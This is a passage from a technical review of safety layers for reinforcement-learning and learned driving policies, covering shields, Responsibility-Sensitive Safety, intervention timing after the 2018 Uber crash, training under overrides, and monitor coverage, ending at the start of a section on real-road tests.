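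The supervisor intervened on 1.621% of learning steps. It found no admissible candidate on 34 learning steps and 15 evaluation steps. The learning episodes lasted a minute each and totaled 38 hours of driving, so during learning this failure occurred about once every 68 minutes on average, or less often if several of the steps belonged to the same incident. A single such step voids the guarantee of a layer whose proof requires an admissible action at every step.

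Mo and colleagues observed no collisions in 2,304 learning and 1,188 evaluation episodes, and they expressly treat this as a simulation result, not a formal guarantee. By the rule of three, the learning episodes alone are consistent with collisions as often as every 13 hours. A variant that ignored acceleration comfort had one collision in its 2,304 learning episodes.

A real car might also have been unable to follow some of the emergency commands. The simulated car exceeded its motion limits on 106 steps, 90 of them when the planner failed to find a solution and used a default plan, and 16 when the supervisor intervened. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², compared with a limit of 2.2 m/s². Koschi and Althoff assume at most 8 m/s² on a good dry road, so a real car would probably have skidded.

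### Adapting to the policy's own risk

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety sets the same safe distance for a skilled policy and a clumsy one. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a safeguard that intervenes according to how well the current policy is likely to cope. The paper tested it on two conventional driver models, and the reinforcement learning was in the safeguard.

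At each 0.75-second step, the safeguard simulates up to 1,200 possible futures, looking 9 seconds ahead. It first estimates the value of letting the policy continue, then searches for a better action. The car earns 5 points for each step without a collision and nothing after a collision, with later points discounted by 5% per step. The safeguard takes over if another action is worth at least 1 point more than the policy's.

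That threshold corresponds to different crash probabilities depending on how far ahead the crash is. A crash 1.5 seconds ahead would lose about 36 points, so if the alternative is completely safe, the safeguard intervenes when the policy's crash probability exceeds about 3%. A crash 4.5 seconds ahead would lose about 19 points, so under the same assumption the safeguard intervenes above about 5%.

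Cao and colleagues compared the safeguard with two benchmarks that ignore the policy. One braked at the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, and the other used worst-case predictions to choose between braking and changing lanes. The comparison used 15,000 simulated drives of up to 30 seconds for each row and safeguard. In each pair below, the benchmark comes first.

| Driver model and emergency actions | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km |
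| --- | --- | --- |
| Car following, braking only | 61 / 54 | 92.6 / 58.3 |
| Car following, braking and steering | 66 / 43 | 96.3 / 51.0 |
| Human-like model, braking and steering | 106 / 78 | 167.7 / 80.5 |

Interventions fell by 37% to 52%, which is far too much to be chance. The evidence on collisions is weaker because the difference of 7 in the first row is smaller than its standard error of about 11, and the differences in the other rows are only about twice their standard errors. Some collisions still occurred, partly because the researchers had made the surrounding drivers unusually aggressive.

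To avoid frequent interventions, Cao and colleagues let the safeguard act only when the gap is already shorter than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, so their adaptation can only loosen that threshold. Where the original rule would require braking, the car carries on if the policy scores highly enough in the search, and the proof no longer applies. The search also predicts other drivers with the same type of model that controls them in the simulator, estimating only its settings. Real drivers may not fit that model, and if it underestimates how suddenly they brake or cut in, the safeguard will leave the policy in control when it should intervene.

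### Adapting to what the camera sees

Koopman and colleagues proposed varying the safe distance with road conditions, which requires a way to recognise those conditions. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in words. Every 2 seconds, the model labels the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting in a front-camera image. A conventional planner, not a reinforcement-learning policy, then drives within limits computed from those labels.

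The program converts the road-surface label into a friction coefficient of 0.8 for dry, 0.4 for wet or 0.2 for snow. Multiplying this by 9.8 m/s² gives the maximum acceleration the tyres can provide for braking and steering combined. The program derives a visibility score from the other three labels. The required gap is the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance, calculated with the braking rate that the friction allows, plus a margin that grows as visibility falls.

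The required gap depends heavily on the friction label. With both cars at 20 m/s and the other parameters as in the earlier worked example, the gap before the visibility margin is added is 15 metres on a dry road, 44 metres on a wet one and 103 metres on snow.

In the hardest test, the car ahead braked to a stop in three combinations of weather and road surface. The adaptive system succeeded in all 54 runs, whereas the same planner with limits fixed for a dry, clear day succeeded in 81.5%. On snow, the adaptive system completed every run, while the fixed version succeeded in 50%, and in 33% with no car ahead, mostly because it took bends too fast and left the lane. In steady following, the adaptive system widened its average gap from 24 metres on a clear day to 48 on an unlit night. These tests took place in the CARLA simulator, and 54 successes in 54 runs are still consistent with a true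 failure rate of about 5%.

A system that mistakes snow for dry road applies the same limits as the fixed version, so the fixed version's results also show what a wrong label could do. After extra training on simulator images, the model got all four labels right in 98.3% of test images, up from 42.5%, and misjudged the road surface in 0.57%. If errors were independent, that would be one wrong surface label every six minutes, though some would make the limits too strict rather than too loose. Real snow, slush and black ice are likely to be harder to recognise than the simulator's versions.

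A correct label can also arrive too late. The model takes 1.18 seconds to process an image, so if the road changes just after one picture, the limits may stay out of date for more than 3 seconds. At 90 km/h, the car covers nearly 80 metres in that time. When the label changes from dry to snow, the required gap in the example jumps from 15 to 103 metres, so a car following at 20 metres is now far too close, as it would be after a cut-in. The proof that it can stop does not apply until it has restored the gap. Yang and colleagues reduce this danger by looking at the road ahead, but the guarantee still depends on the new limits arriving while the car has enough grip and distance to meet them.

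## When to intervene: the 2018 Uber crash and tests of trigger timing

A safety layer can identify a danger correctly and still act too late. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never braked hard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct those seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

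The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own driving system and a human operator in the driver's seat. The system used separate stages to identify objects, predict their paths and plan the car's motion, rather than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. But it had a rule that delayed emergency braking to limit false alarms, and a designer could put the same rule around a learned policy.

### The last six seconds

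The software assigned each object a class and predicted its path from that class and the object's earlier positions. It usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated objects classed as "other" as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions.

| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path |
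| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

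The software did not predict that Herzberg would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, although she was walking towards it. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, when steering around her was no longer possible.

### A one-second wait

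Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began "action suppression". It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

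After the one-second wait, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began slowing the car gradually. This almost ruled out automatic emergency braking for a real hazard, because the wait began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision, and the car was closer by the time it ended. Braking within the limits could then be enough only if the hazard had moved or the software's earlier assessment was wrong.

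At 17 m/s, close to the Uber car's speed at impact, a car travels 17 metres during a one-second wait. Braking at 7 m/s² over that distance would slow it to about 7 m/s. In Tempe, the car was going slightly faster and covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the wait.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. At 5 m/s² per second, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², but only 1.2 seconds remained. The table gives rough estimates, from the recorded speeds, of what braking without the wait would have achieved.

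| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching Herzberg's position |
| --- | --- |
| What happened: only the gentle slowing for a planned turn | 17 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 5 m/s² per second | 14 m/s |
| Up to 7 m/s², building at 20 m/s² per second | 10 m/s |
| 9 m/s² at once, about what police found the car could do on that road | Stops just short |

The last row is idealised, since real brakes take time to build up pressure. Recognising the danger sooner would have helped more than any of these changes. Within its original limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and it still had that much distance 2.2 seconds before impact. At that point the situation would not have counted as an emergency, so the wait would not have applied.

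Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds and looked up about one second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her distraction by her phone, and that Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators contributed.

### The factory brakes

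The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated its system in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at under 10 mph. Uber's rule withheld hard braking when the car could not stop in time, even though slowing down could still have prevented the crash.

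The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which favoured Volvo's system. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo rated the system for pedestrians.

According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then removed the wait, raised the limit on braking build-up to 20 m/s² per second, and allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and left Volvo's emergency braking on. When Uber ran its new software on the recorded sensor data, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before it. Most of the gain therefore came from better perception and prediction.

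Uber reported no increase in false alarms after the changes. But by then it was testing at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the report is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

### False alarms against missed hazards

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile test route about 50,000 times, so one false alarm every 1,000 miles would have caused about 560 needless emergency stops, each endangering the car behind. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit an Uber car from behind, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking caused any of them.

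If a crash is C times as bad as a needless stop and braking would certainly prevent it, braking is worthwhile when the probability of a crash, p, satisfies p × C > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + C). With C = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so a well-designed layer could brake needlessly hundreds of times for each crash it prevents. Waiting for more evidence would reduce needless stops but leave the car less distance to stop when braking is needed.

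*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in the CARLA simulator. The driving policy, SimLingo, had learned by imitating recorded expert driving. In the paper's method, an expert planner with exact knowledge of nearby traffic takes over in dangerous moments, and the policy then trains on the expert's actions.

One study compared ways of triggering a takeover on the same 975 stretches of driving, 276 of which ended in a collision. One trigger activated when the time to collision fell below 1 second. It missed only 5 collisions, but it also activated in 416 of the 699 collision-free stretches. The study's own trigger simulates full braking along the current path and activates only if the car would still collide. It activated in 204 of the collision-free stretches, but it missed 56 collisions. Many of the misses involved contact with roadside objects, such as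 open car doors, that the expert did not represent properly.

Zhong and colleagues prefer the later trigger because they want the policy to reach dangerous situations and learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to a layer that protects passengers, for which missing a fifth of collisions would be a serious weakness.

In a test of takeover timing, the car hit the road user that had triggered the takeover in 11.1% of cases at the default timing. Delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds, or about 5 metres at 17 m/s, raised this to 28.0%. Taking over up to 0.3 seconds earlier brought no clear improvement, which suggests that the remaining collisions came mainly from prediction errors. The test covered only cases in which the expert had already found an escape, so it does not show that the same timing would suit a weaker fallback.

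When the expert found no way to avoid an imminent collision, it still braked fully. The car then hit the triggering road user in only about 17% of cases, partly because the planner treats vehicles as larger than they are. Collisions that look unavoidable often do not happen, which is further evidence against Uber's original rule.

### Persistence rules and separate thresholds

A persistence rule makes the layer wait until several readings agree. The table compares three rules for a sensor that takes 20 readings a second. Its assumptions are that 1% of readings are false alarms, that a real hazard shows up in half the readings, and that errors are independent.

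| Alarms needed | Average time between false interventions | Average time to respond to a real hazard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 5 seconds | 0.1 s |
| Two out of four | 3 minutes | 0.2 s |
| Three in a row | 14 hours | 0.7 s |

Requiring three alarms in a row nearly eliminates false interventions, but it delays the layer's response by about 0.7 seconds, during which a car at 17 m/s travels 12 metres. If the hazard triggered the alarm in 90% of readings, the average response would take less than 0.2 seconds. A persistence rule is therefore most dangerous when the alarm is intermittent. Uber's software had a similar weakness, because it discarded the record of Herzberg's movement each time it reclassified her.

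Real errors are rarely independent. A shadow that looks like an obstacle in one reading will probably look like one in the next, so a persistence requirement removes fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

Zhong and colleagues make the rule depend on urgency, so that it delays intervention only when there is some time to spare. If the predicted collision is less than 1 second away, a single reading is enough for the expert to take over. If it is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, the expert takes over only when two out of four readings confirm that an escape is both needed and available.

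*AutoAgent0* (2026) reports a case where a persistence rule failed. The study compares several safety layers around SparseDriveV2, a policy trained on driving demonstrations and left unchanged during the tests. One layer measures how undecided the policy is between its candidate paths and intervenes after three consecutive high readings. In one simulated scene with a pedestrian in the lane, there were fewer than three high readings in a row, so the layer did not intervene, and the car hit the pedestrian. A layer based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) avoided the collision in the same scene.

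At 20 readings a second, three readings take no more than 0.15 seconds, so the delay was small. The choice of measurement was probably a bigger problem, because this monitor, like *SMARLA*, relies on the policy's own scores and can miss the same dangers the policy misses.

The RSS design in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* returns control only once the gap is safe by some margin. This margin is needed even at a steady distance because readings are noisy. If a layer took over below 20 metres and handed back control above 20, a true gap of 20 metres with readings that vary randomly by half a metre could make control switch about ten times a second. Returning control only above 23 metres would prevent this. The indecision monitor does something similar by requiring five consecutive low readings to release control, compared with three high ones to take over.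 This makes sense because releasing control slightly late usually delays the car only a little, whereas taking over late leaves it less distance to stop.

### A braking request that lost

The RSS layer failed in a different scene, with animals crossing the road. It requested braking early enough to be considered, but the program kept the policy's original plan because that plan scored higher. The layer braked later, but the car still collided.

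In this comparison, a correction replaces the policy's plan only if it scores higher. The score is zero if the program predicts an imminent collision. Otherwise, for a plan that stays on the road, it is normally

(5 × time-to-collision check + 5 × progress + 2 × lane keeping) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Full progress means covering 20 metres in 4 seconds. A car travelling at 5 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops after about 3 metres, so its plan scores at most 0.65. Continuing at 5 m/s scores 1 if the program sees no conflict. The braking request can therefore win only if the scoring program also detects the danger, and the RSS layer no longer provides an independent check.

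The main system in *AutoAgent0* instead rejects any plan that scores below a minimum. If no plan from the policy passes, a vision-language model selects a recovery manoeuvre. If no manoeuvre passes either, the car brakes. The table shows how changing the minimum score affected results on 34 simulated routes.

| Minimum score | Collisions | Routes that timed out | Successful routes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
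| 0.01 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 0.40 | 4 | 2 | 29 |
| 0.43 | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 0.45 | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 8 | 26 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

The strictest setting eliminated collisions, but the car ran out of time on more than a third of the routes. The study uses a setting of 0.43, which had the most successes. With so few routes, the differences between 0.40, 0.43 and 0.45 could easily be due to chance.

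These results also leave out the time the vision-language model takes to select a recovery manoeuvre, typically about 4 seconds, because the simulator pauses while it does so. A car travelling at 17 m/s would cover around 70 metres in that time. According to the study, a real car would need a separate low-level safety controller during the wait.

### Takeover paths the car could not follow

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) tests a risk threshold on TransFuser++, a driving network trained by imitation. The safety layer gives each location a risk value, which is high near other vehicles, off the road and in junctions where the car must give way. If the highest value along the network's planned path exceeds 0.7, a conventional planner takes over and searches for a path with less risk. The researchers chose 0.7 by experiment.

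In each of 160 simulated runs, a car or an ambulance ran a red light in front of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle hit the other vehicle in 48 runs without the safety layer and in 5 with it.

However, the layer caused 7 collisions with trees or fences, where there had been none before. In these runs, the planner steered away from the other vehicle along a path that turned too sharply for the car to follow. Total collisions fell from 48 to 12, a reduction of 75%. Janssen and colleagues report a reduction of 89%, which counts only collisions with vehicles. A newer driving network with no added layer had 8 collisions in the same scenarios, all with the other vehicle.

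An earlier trigger might have left room for a gentler turn. The network plans only 12.5 metres ahead, so at 15 m/s, the planner's maximum speed, the layer checks the next 0.8 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes 14 metres at the planner's maximum braking of 8 m/s². The risk values spread around each vehicle, which gives some extra warning, but at high speed the layer may still act too late to avoid a collision by braking alone.

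The software also ran slower than real time and got some of its information about other vehicles directly from the simulator. On a real road, computing and sensing delays would postpone the takeover further, and the 0.3-second test by Zhong and colleagues shows how damaging even a short delay can be.

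## What a policy learns while it is being overridden

Designers can add a safety layer to a finished policy or train the policy with the layer active. Adding it afterwards keeps training simple, but the layer may put the car in situations that were rare in training, such as travelling much slower than the surrounding traffic after hard braking. Training with the layer active exposes the policy to those situations. It also prevents crashes during training, which matters for a real robot but hardly at all in a simulator.

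A policy may not learn to avoid mistakes if the safety layer prevents their consequences during training. Oh and Nguyen (2026) describe a common view that hard safety constraints during training interfere with learning and limit the final policy's performance. In lane-changing tests by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, training with the safety layer had no clear benefit over switching it on only after training.

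### Which action gets the credit

Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. When a safety layer overrides the policy, the designer has to choose whether to credit the reward to the action the policy proposed or the one the car executed.

Suppose the car is closing on a slower one, and the policy can choose "carry on" or "brake". Braking earns a reward of 0.6. Carrying on would cause a crash, worth −50, but the layer always replaces it with braking. If the policy proposes "carry on" with probability p and the program credits the proposed action, the average update to the policy's preference is proportional to

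p × (1 − p) × (reward for proposing "carry on" − reward for proposing "brake")

Without the layer, the last factor is −50.6 and p falls quickly. With the layer, both proposals lead to braking and earn 0.6, so the factor is zero and training does not lower p. A policy that starts with p = 0.9, perhaps because carrying on is right in most similar situations, will keep proposing to carry on about nine times in ten. If someone removes the layer, the car will crash about nine times in ten.

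Crediting the executed action doesn't solve the problem. A method such as DQN would correctly learn that braking is worth 0.6, but it would never observe the result of carrying on. If its estimate for carrying on started at 0.8, nothing in this situation would correct it, and the policy would still prefer to carry on. Methods such as PPO have a further difficulty because their formulas assume that the policy chose the recorded action.

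Penalizing each override helps the policy learn to brake. If the program deducts 0.2 from the reward whenever the safety layer intervenes, proposing "carry on" earns 0.4 and proposing "brake" earns 0.6, so p, the probability of proposing "carry on", falls.

Action projection can even train a policy to request actions beyond the shield's limit. In the earlier merging example, Hegde and Bouroche's shield reduced a requested acceleration of 3 m/s² to 1.1. Suppose faster driving earns more reward, and the policy explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² to its requests. If the mean request is 1.1, the car accelerates at only 0.9 on average, because the shield removes the upward noise but not the downward noise. If the mean request is 3, the car accelerates at 1.1 almost every time. Training therefore moves the request further beyond the limit.

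### Part of the environment or part of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025; journal version March 2026) compares two ways of training with a projection layer.

If the safety layer is treated as part of the environment, training credits the reward to the action the policy proposed, and the policy learns the layer's effect only through its rewards. If the layer is treated as the last step of the policy, training credits the reward to the executed action and uses the derivative of the layer's projection to calculate how a different proposal would have changed that action.

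Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable performance is the same in both versions. For some algorithms, including A2C, the two versions also produce identical updates, because A2C samples its actions from a learned distribution and estimates only the value of each state. The proof does not cover PPO, the algorithm used with the Munich group's driving layers.

The versions do differ for algorithms such as TD3, which output a single action and improve it by following the slope of its estimated value. Projection moves many unsafe actions to the same point on the edge of the safe set. In the merging example, requests for 2, 3 and 5 m/s² all become 1.1 m/s². Markgraf and colleagues call this effect action aliasing.

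In the environment version, an accurate value estimate is therefore flat above 1.1, so it gives no gradient to lower the policy's output. In the policy version, the value estimate covers only safe actions, but the derivative of the projection is zero above 1.1, which also cancels the update. If the layer corrects steering and acceleration together, the policy can still learn to shift its proposed action along the edge of the safe set, but not straight back towards the set. At a corner, it may not learn to shift along the edge either.

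The environment version has a practical advantage here because a learned value estimate is never perfectly flat, and its errors may leave enough slope for the policy to improve. In the policy version, the derivative is exactly zero, which always blocks that part of the update.

### Remedies for action aliasing

In the environment version, designers usually subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalty = w × (distance between proposed and executed action)²

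The weight w sets the size of the penalty for corrections. Because this penalty is part of the reward, the value estimate also includes expected penalties for future corrections.

In the policy version, designers usually add the same squared distance to the training loss. This extra term depends only on the current step. It also falls to zero at the edge of the safe set, so it can't move the policy further inside. Markgraf and colleagues instead propose a penalty critic, a second network that predicts future penalties and can move the policy away from the edge.

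They tested these remedies on four simulated non-driving tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering a point robot around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table gives the average return (total reward) and the number of interventions per episode for TD3 on three of the tasks. Returns closer to zero are better. The results for each remedy use the weight that gave its best return.

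| Training method | Drone: return / interventions | Robot: return / interventions | Building: return / interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Environment version | −49.4 / 194 | −34.2 / 84 | −16.1 / 17 |
| Environment version with penalty | −42.8 / 46 | −32.7 / 80 | −18.7 / 3 |
| Policy version | −66.3 / 200 | −51.3 / 82 | −26.5 / 23 |
| Policy version with extra loss | −49.3 / 193 | −26.1 / 44 | −13.6 / 16 |
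| Policy version with penalty critic | −44.3 / 135 | −31.0 / 43 | −12.6 / 12 |

Without a remedy, the trained drone policies apparently still needed correction at almost every step. They had learned to use the safety layer as part of the controls. The policy version did worse than the environment version on all three tasks, partly because some training runs failed to converge. With a remedy, at least one form of the policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

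Choosing the penalty weight is difficult. In the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1. In the robot task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1 and raised interventions from 84 to 97. The table's results for the remedies are somewhat too favorable, because each weight was chosen using the same test results that the table reports.

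There is some evidence from driving that penalties help. In simulation, Wang's traffic-rule agent reached more of its goals when it was penalized for needing correction.

### Changing the action before an emergency

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) tries to avoid the abrupt braking that fail-safe manoeuvres can cause. Each action from the robot's policy lasts for several control steps, and at every step a shield checks that the robot could still stop safely. An action may pass this check at first and fail it at a later step, which triggers a fail-safe stop.

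The added check tests the whole action, followed by a stop, before the robot starts it. If the check fails, the program changes the action. "Proactive replacement" tries random alternatives until one passes, while "proactive projection" looks for a safe target close to the original one. If the search fails, the robot takes a neutral action, such as staying still. The original shield remains active throughout.

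One experiment used a simulated robot arm working near a person. With the shield alone, fail-safe interventions occurred on 2.5% of the policy's steps. Adding either proactive method reduced this to about 0.25%. Replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. In a separate set of navigation tasks, projection was more effective because replacement's random search often failed to find a safe alternative.

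A fixed penalty was much harder to use. In one navigation task, deducting 0.01 points per intervention had no effect on how often the shield intervened. Deducting 0.1 made the policy prioritize avoiding interventions over everything else, and its performance collapsed.

However, the tenfold reduction is only in fail-safe manoeuvres. The program also overrides the policy when it changes an action in advance, so the result does not show that the policy learned to propose safer actions. A similar method might still make a car more comfortable by replacing some late, hard braking with earlier, gentler corrections.

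### Taking the filter away

If a policy has learned to respect the layer's rule, a designer might try running it without the layer. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) does this after training for a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position. During training, a barrier-function filter corrects the policy's actions, and the reward includes a penalty that grows with how far the proposed action breaks the barrier rule and how far it lies from the corrected action.

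The first experiment measured the effect of each part in a simulation where a round agent crosses a flat area to reach a goal while avoiding obstacles and walls. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random layouts.

| Used during training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
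| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with the filter alone performed almost perfectly with the filter on, but did worse once it was removed than a policy trained without one. This is the two-action problem on a larger scale. The difference between 38.7% and 51.4% is far too large to come from the choice of test layouts, but the paper gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

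When the filter is removed, nearly all of the policy's remaining safety comes from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty during training raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference smaller than its standard error. The filter made a larger difference when training included random disturbances to the agent's motion, raising the rate from 87.6% to 91.7%. It also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

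Removing the filter from the best policy raised its failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues prove a lower bound on the safety margin when a controller that obeys the barrier rule moves the agent in small time steps. Without the filter, the network is not guaranteed to obey that rule, so the proof does not cover the unfiltered policy, and the evidence for it is its measured success rate.

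The humanoid robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter, including 30-centimetre steps on which a policy trained without the method stumbled. These demonstrations show that the approach can work on real hardware, but they don't establish a failure rate. There is little reason to give up the filter's protection in a car, because the correction is a short formula that takes almost no time to compute, and noisy measurements would affect an unfiltered policy too.

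### A better driver and a less effective monitor

Even a policy that trains without a safety layer can change how well the layer works. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied this in the CARLA simulator. They saved a reinforcement-learning driving policy at five stages of training and tested each version with the same safety monitor. The monitor uses a laser scanner to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and brakes when the car is too close to stop safely.

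Each policy drove 2,400 simulated trips, one for each combination of 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random seeds. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the same actions with the monitor running, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The monitor's "coverage" is the share of crashes it prevented.

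The table compares the second and fifth versions of the policy, averaged over the four traffic levels.

| | Second version | Fifth version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share prevented by the monitor | 75% | 58% |
| Prevented crashes per km | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Remaining crashes per km | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Further training made the policy safer on its own, but the car crashed slightly more often when the monitor was used. Crashes the monitor could prevent fell by 46%, while those it could not prevent rose by 13%. The monitored car did worse with the later policy at all four traffic levels, by 4% to 18%.

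Coverage can stay steady as training reduces crashes. Between the first and second versions, the crash rate in the lightest traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per km, and the monitor still prevented 76% of crashes. Training had reduced the crashes the monitor prevented and those it did not by about the same proportion.

The later fall in coverage is far too large to be chance, but the rise in remaining crashes is less certain. Each policy could crash at most 2,400 times, so the 13% increase is at most about two and a half times its standard error. All five versions came from a single training run, and other runs might produce a different pattern.

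The simulated policies drove very poorly, and even the best crashed about once every 3.4 km in the lightest traffic. Terrosi and colleagues present their results as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is in real cars.

The test also leaves out any harm the monitor might cause. The monitor raised false alarms on 0.4% to 1% of steps. At ten steps per second, even 0.5% means one false alarm every 20 seconds on average, and braking each time could cause rear-end crashes. In the two heaviest traffic conditions, the false-alarm rate doubled between the first and fifth versions, so the monitor's false alarms also depended on the policy.

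### Why a catch rate does not carry over

The share of crashes that a monitor prevents depends on which dangerous situations the policy creates. Suppose a monitor prevents 90% of crashes with a car ahead but only 10% of crashes with a vehicle coming from the side. The table shows what could happen over the same distance before and after retraining.

| | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
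| Dangerous approaches to a car ahead | 90 | 10 |
| Dangerous encounters from the side | 10 | 20 |
| Crashes prevented | 81 + 1 = 82 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Share prevented | 82% | 37% |
| Crashes remaining | 18 | 19 |

The new policy creates less than a third as many dangerous situations, but the car crashes slightly more often. A tester who assumed the monitor would still prevent 82% of crashes would expect about 5 crashes instead of 19.

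The example assumes that the new policy handles side traffic worse than the old one. If dangerous encounters from the side had stayed at 10, the remaining crashes would have fallen from 18 to 10. The share prevented would still have dropped to 50%, and someone using the old share would have predicted fewer than 4 crashes.

Training can easily produce this pattern if the situations a simple monitor handles well, such as approaching a clearly visible car, are also common and easy for a policy to learn. The situations the policy has not learned to handle are then more likely to be ones where the monitor detects the danger too late or not at all.

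Terrosi and colleagues combined the fifth policy's crash rate with the coverage measured on the second policy to predict 0.107 crashes per km. The rate they observed was 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

Developers need to test the policy and monitor together after every retraining, even though reusing the old coverage would save a great deal of testing. Suppose a policy would crash once every 10,000 km without a monitor, and the monitor prevents 99.9% of those crashes. Multiplying the crash rate by the 0.1% of crashes that the monitor misses gives one crash every 10 million km. Developers could check the two rates separately in far fewer kilometres than they would need to confirm the combined figure, but the calculation is valid only if both rates come from the same policy in the same conditions.

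Terrosi and colleagues did not train a policy with the monitor active, but they ask whether using its alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage. It plausibly could, because penalising alerts teaches a policy to avoid the dangers the monitor detects but not the ones it misses.

A layer with a conditional guarantee does not have this problem as long as its assumptions hold. Pek and Althoff's verified escapes, for example, are meant to keep the car safe even when the intended motion is random. But retraining can change how often the car's safety depends on those assumptions being exactly right. A policy that constantly commands too much acceleration will keep the car at the edge of the safe set, where slightly overestimating the braking power or the gap can cause a crash. Such errors are less dangerous when the policy usually keeps the car well inside the set.

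## Safety layers on real roads

On a real road, a safety layer also has to cope with late data, lost connections and a human driver who can take over at any moment. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium of American universities ran the largest published road test of a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning. It put about 100 cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The researchers needed safety measures to run the test, but they did not set out to study them.

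### Two ways to control a production car

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central server calculated target speeds from traffic data and sent them to the cars over the mobile network. A program in each car decided how to follow them. In the Nissans and Cadillacs, the program could change only the speed and gap settings of the adaptive cruise control, as a driver does with the buttons on the steering wheel. In the Toyotas, it commanded acceleration directly.

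Changing the cruise control's settings leaves its own safety functions in control. Direct commands override those functions, so the program for the Toyotas needed a separate safety layer to prevent rear-end collisions. It also needed a routine to restore a normal gap gently after another car cut in.

The learned policy ran on the Nissans. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 80 cars used it on each of two mornings and 100 on a third.

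### Limits on the learned output

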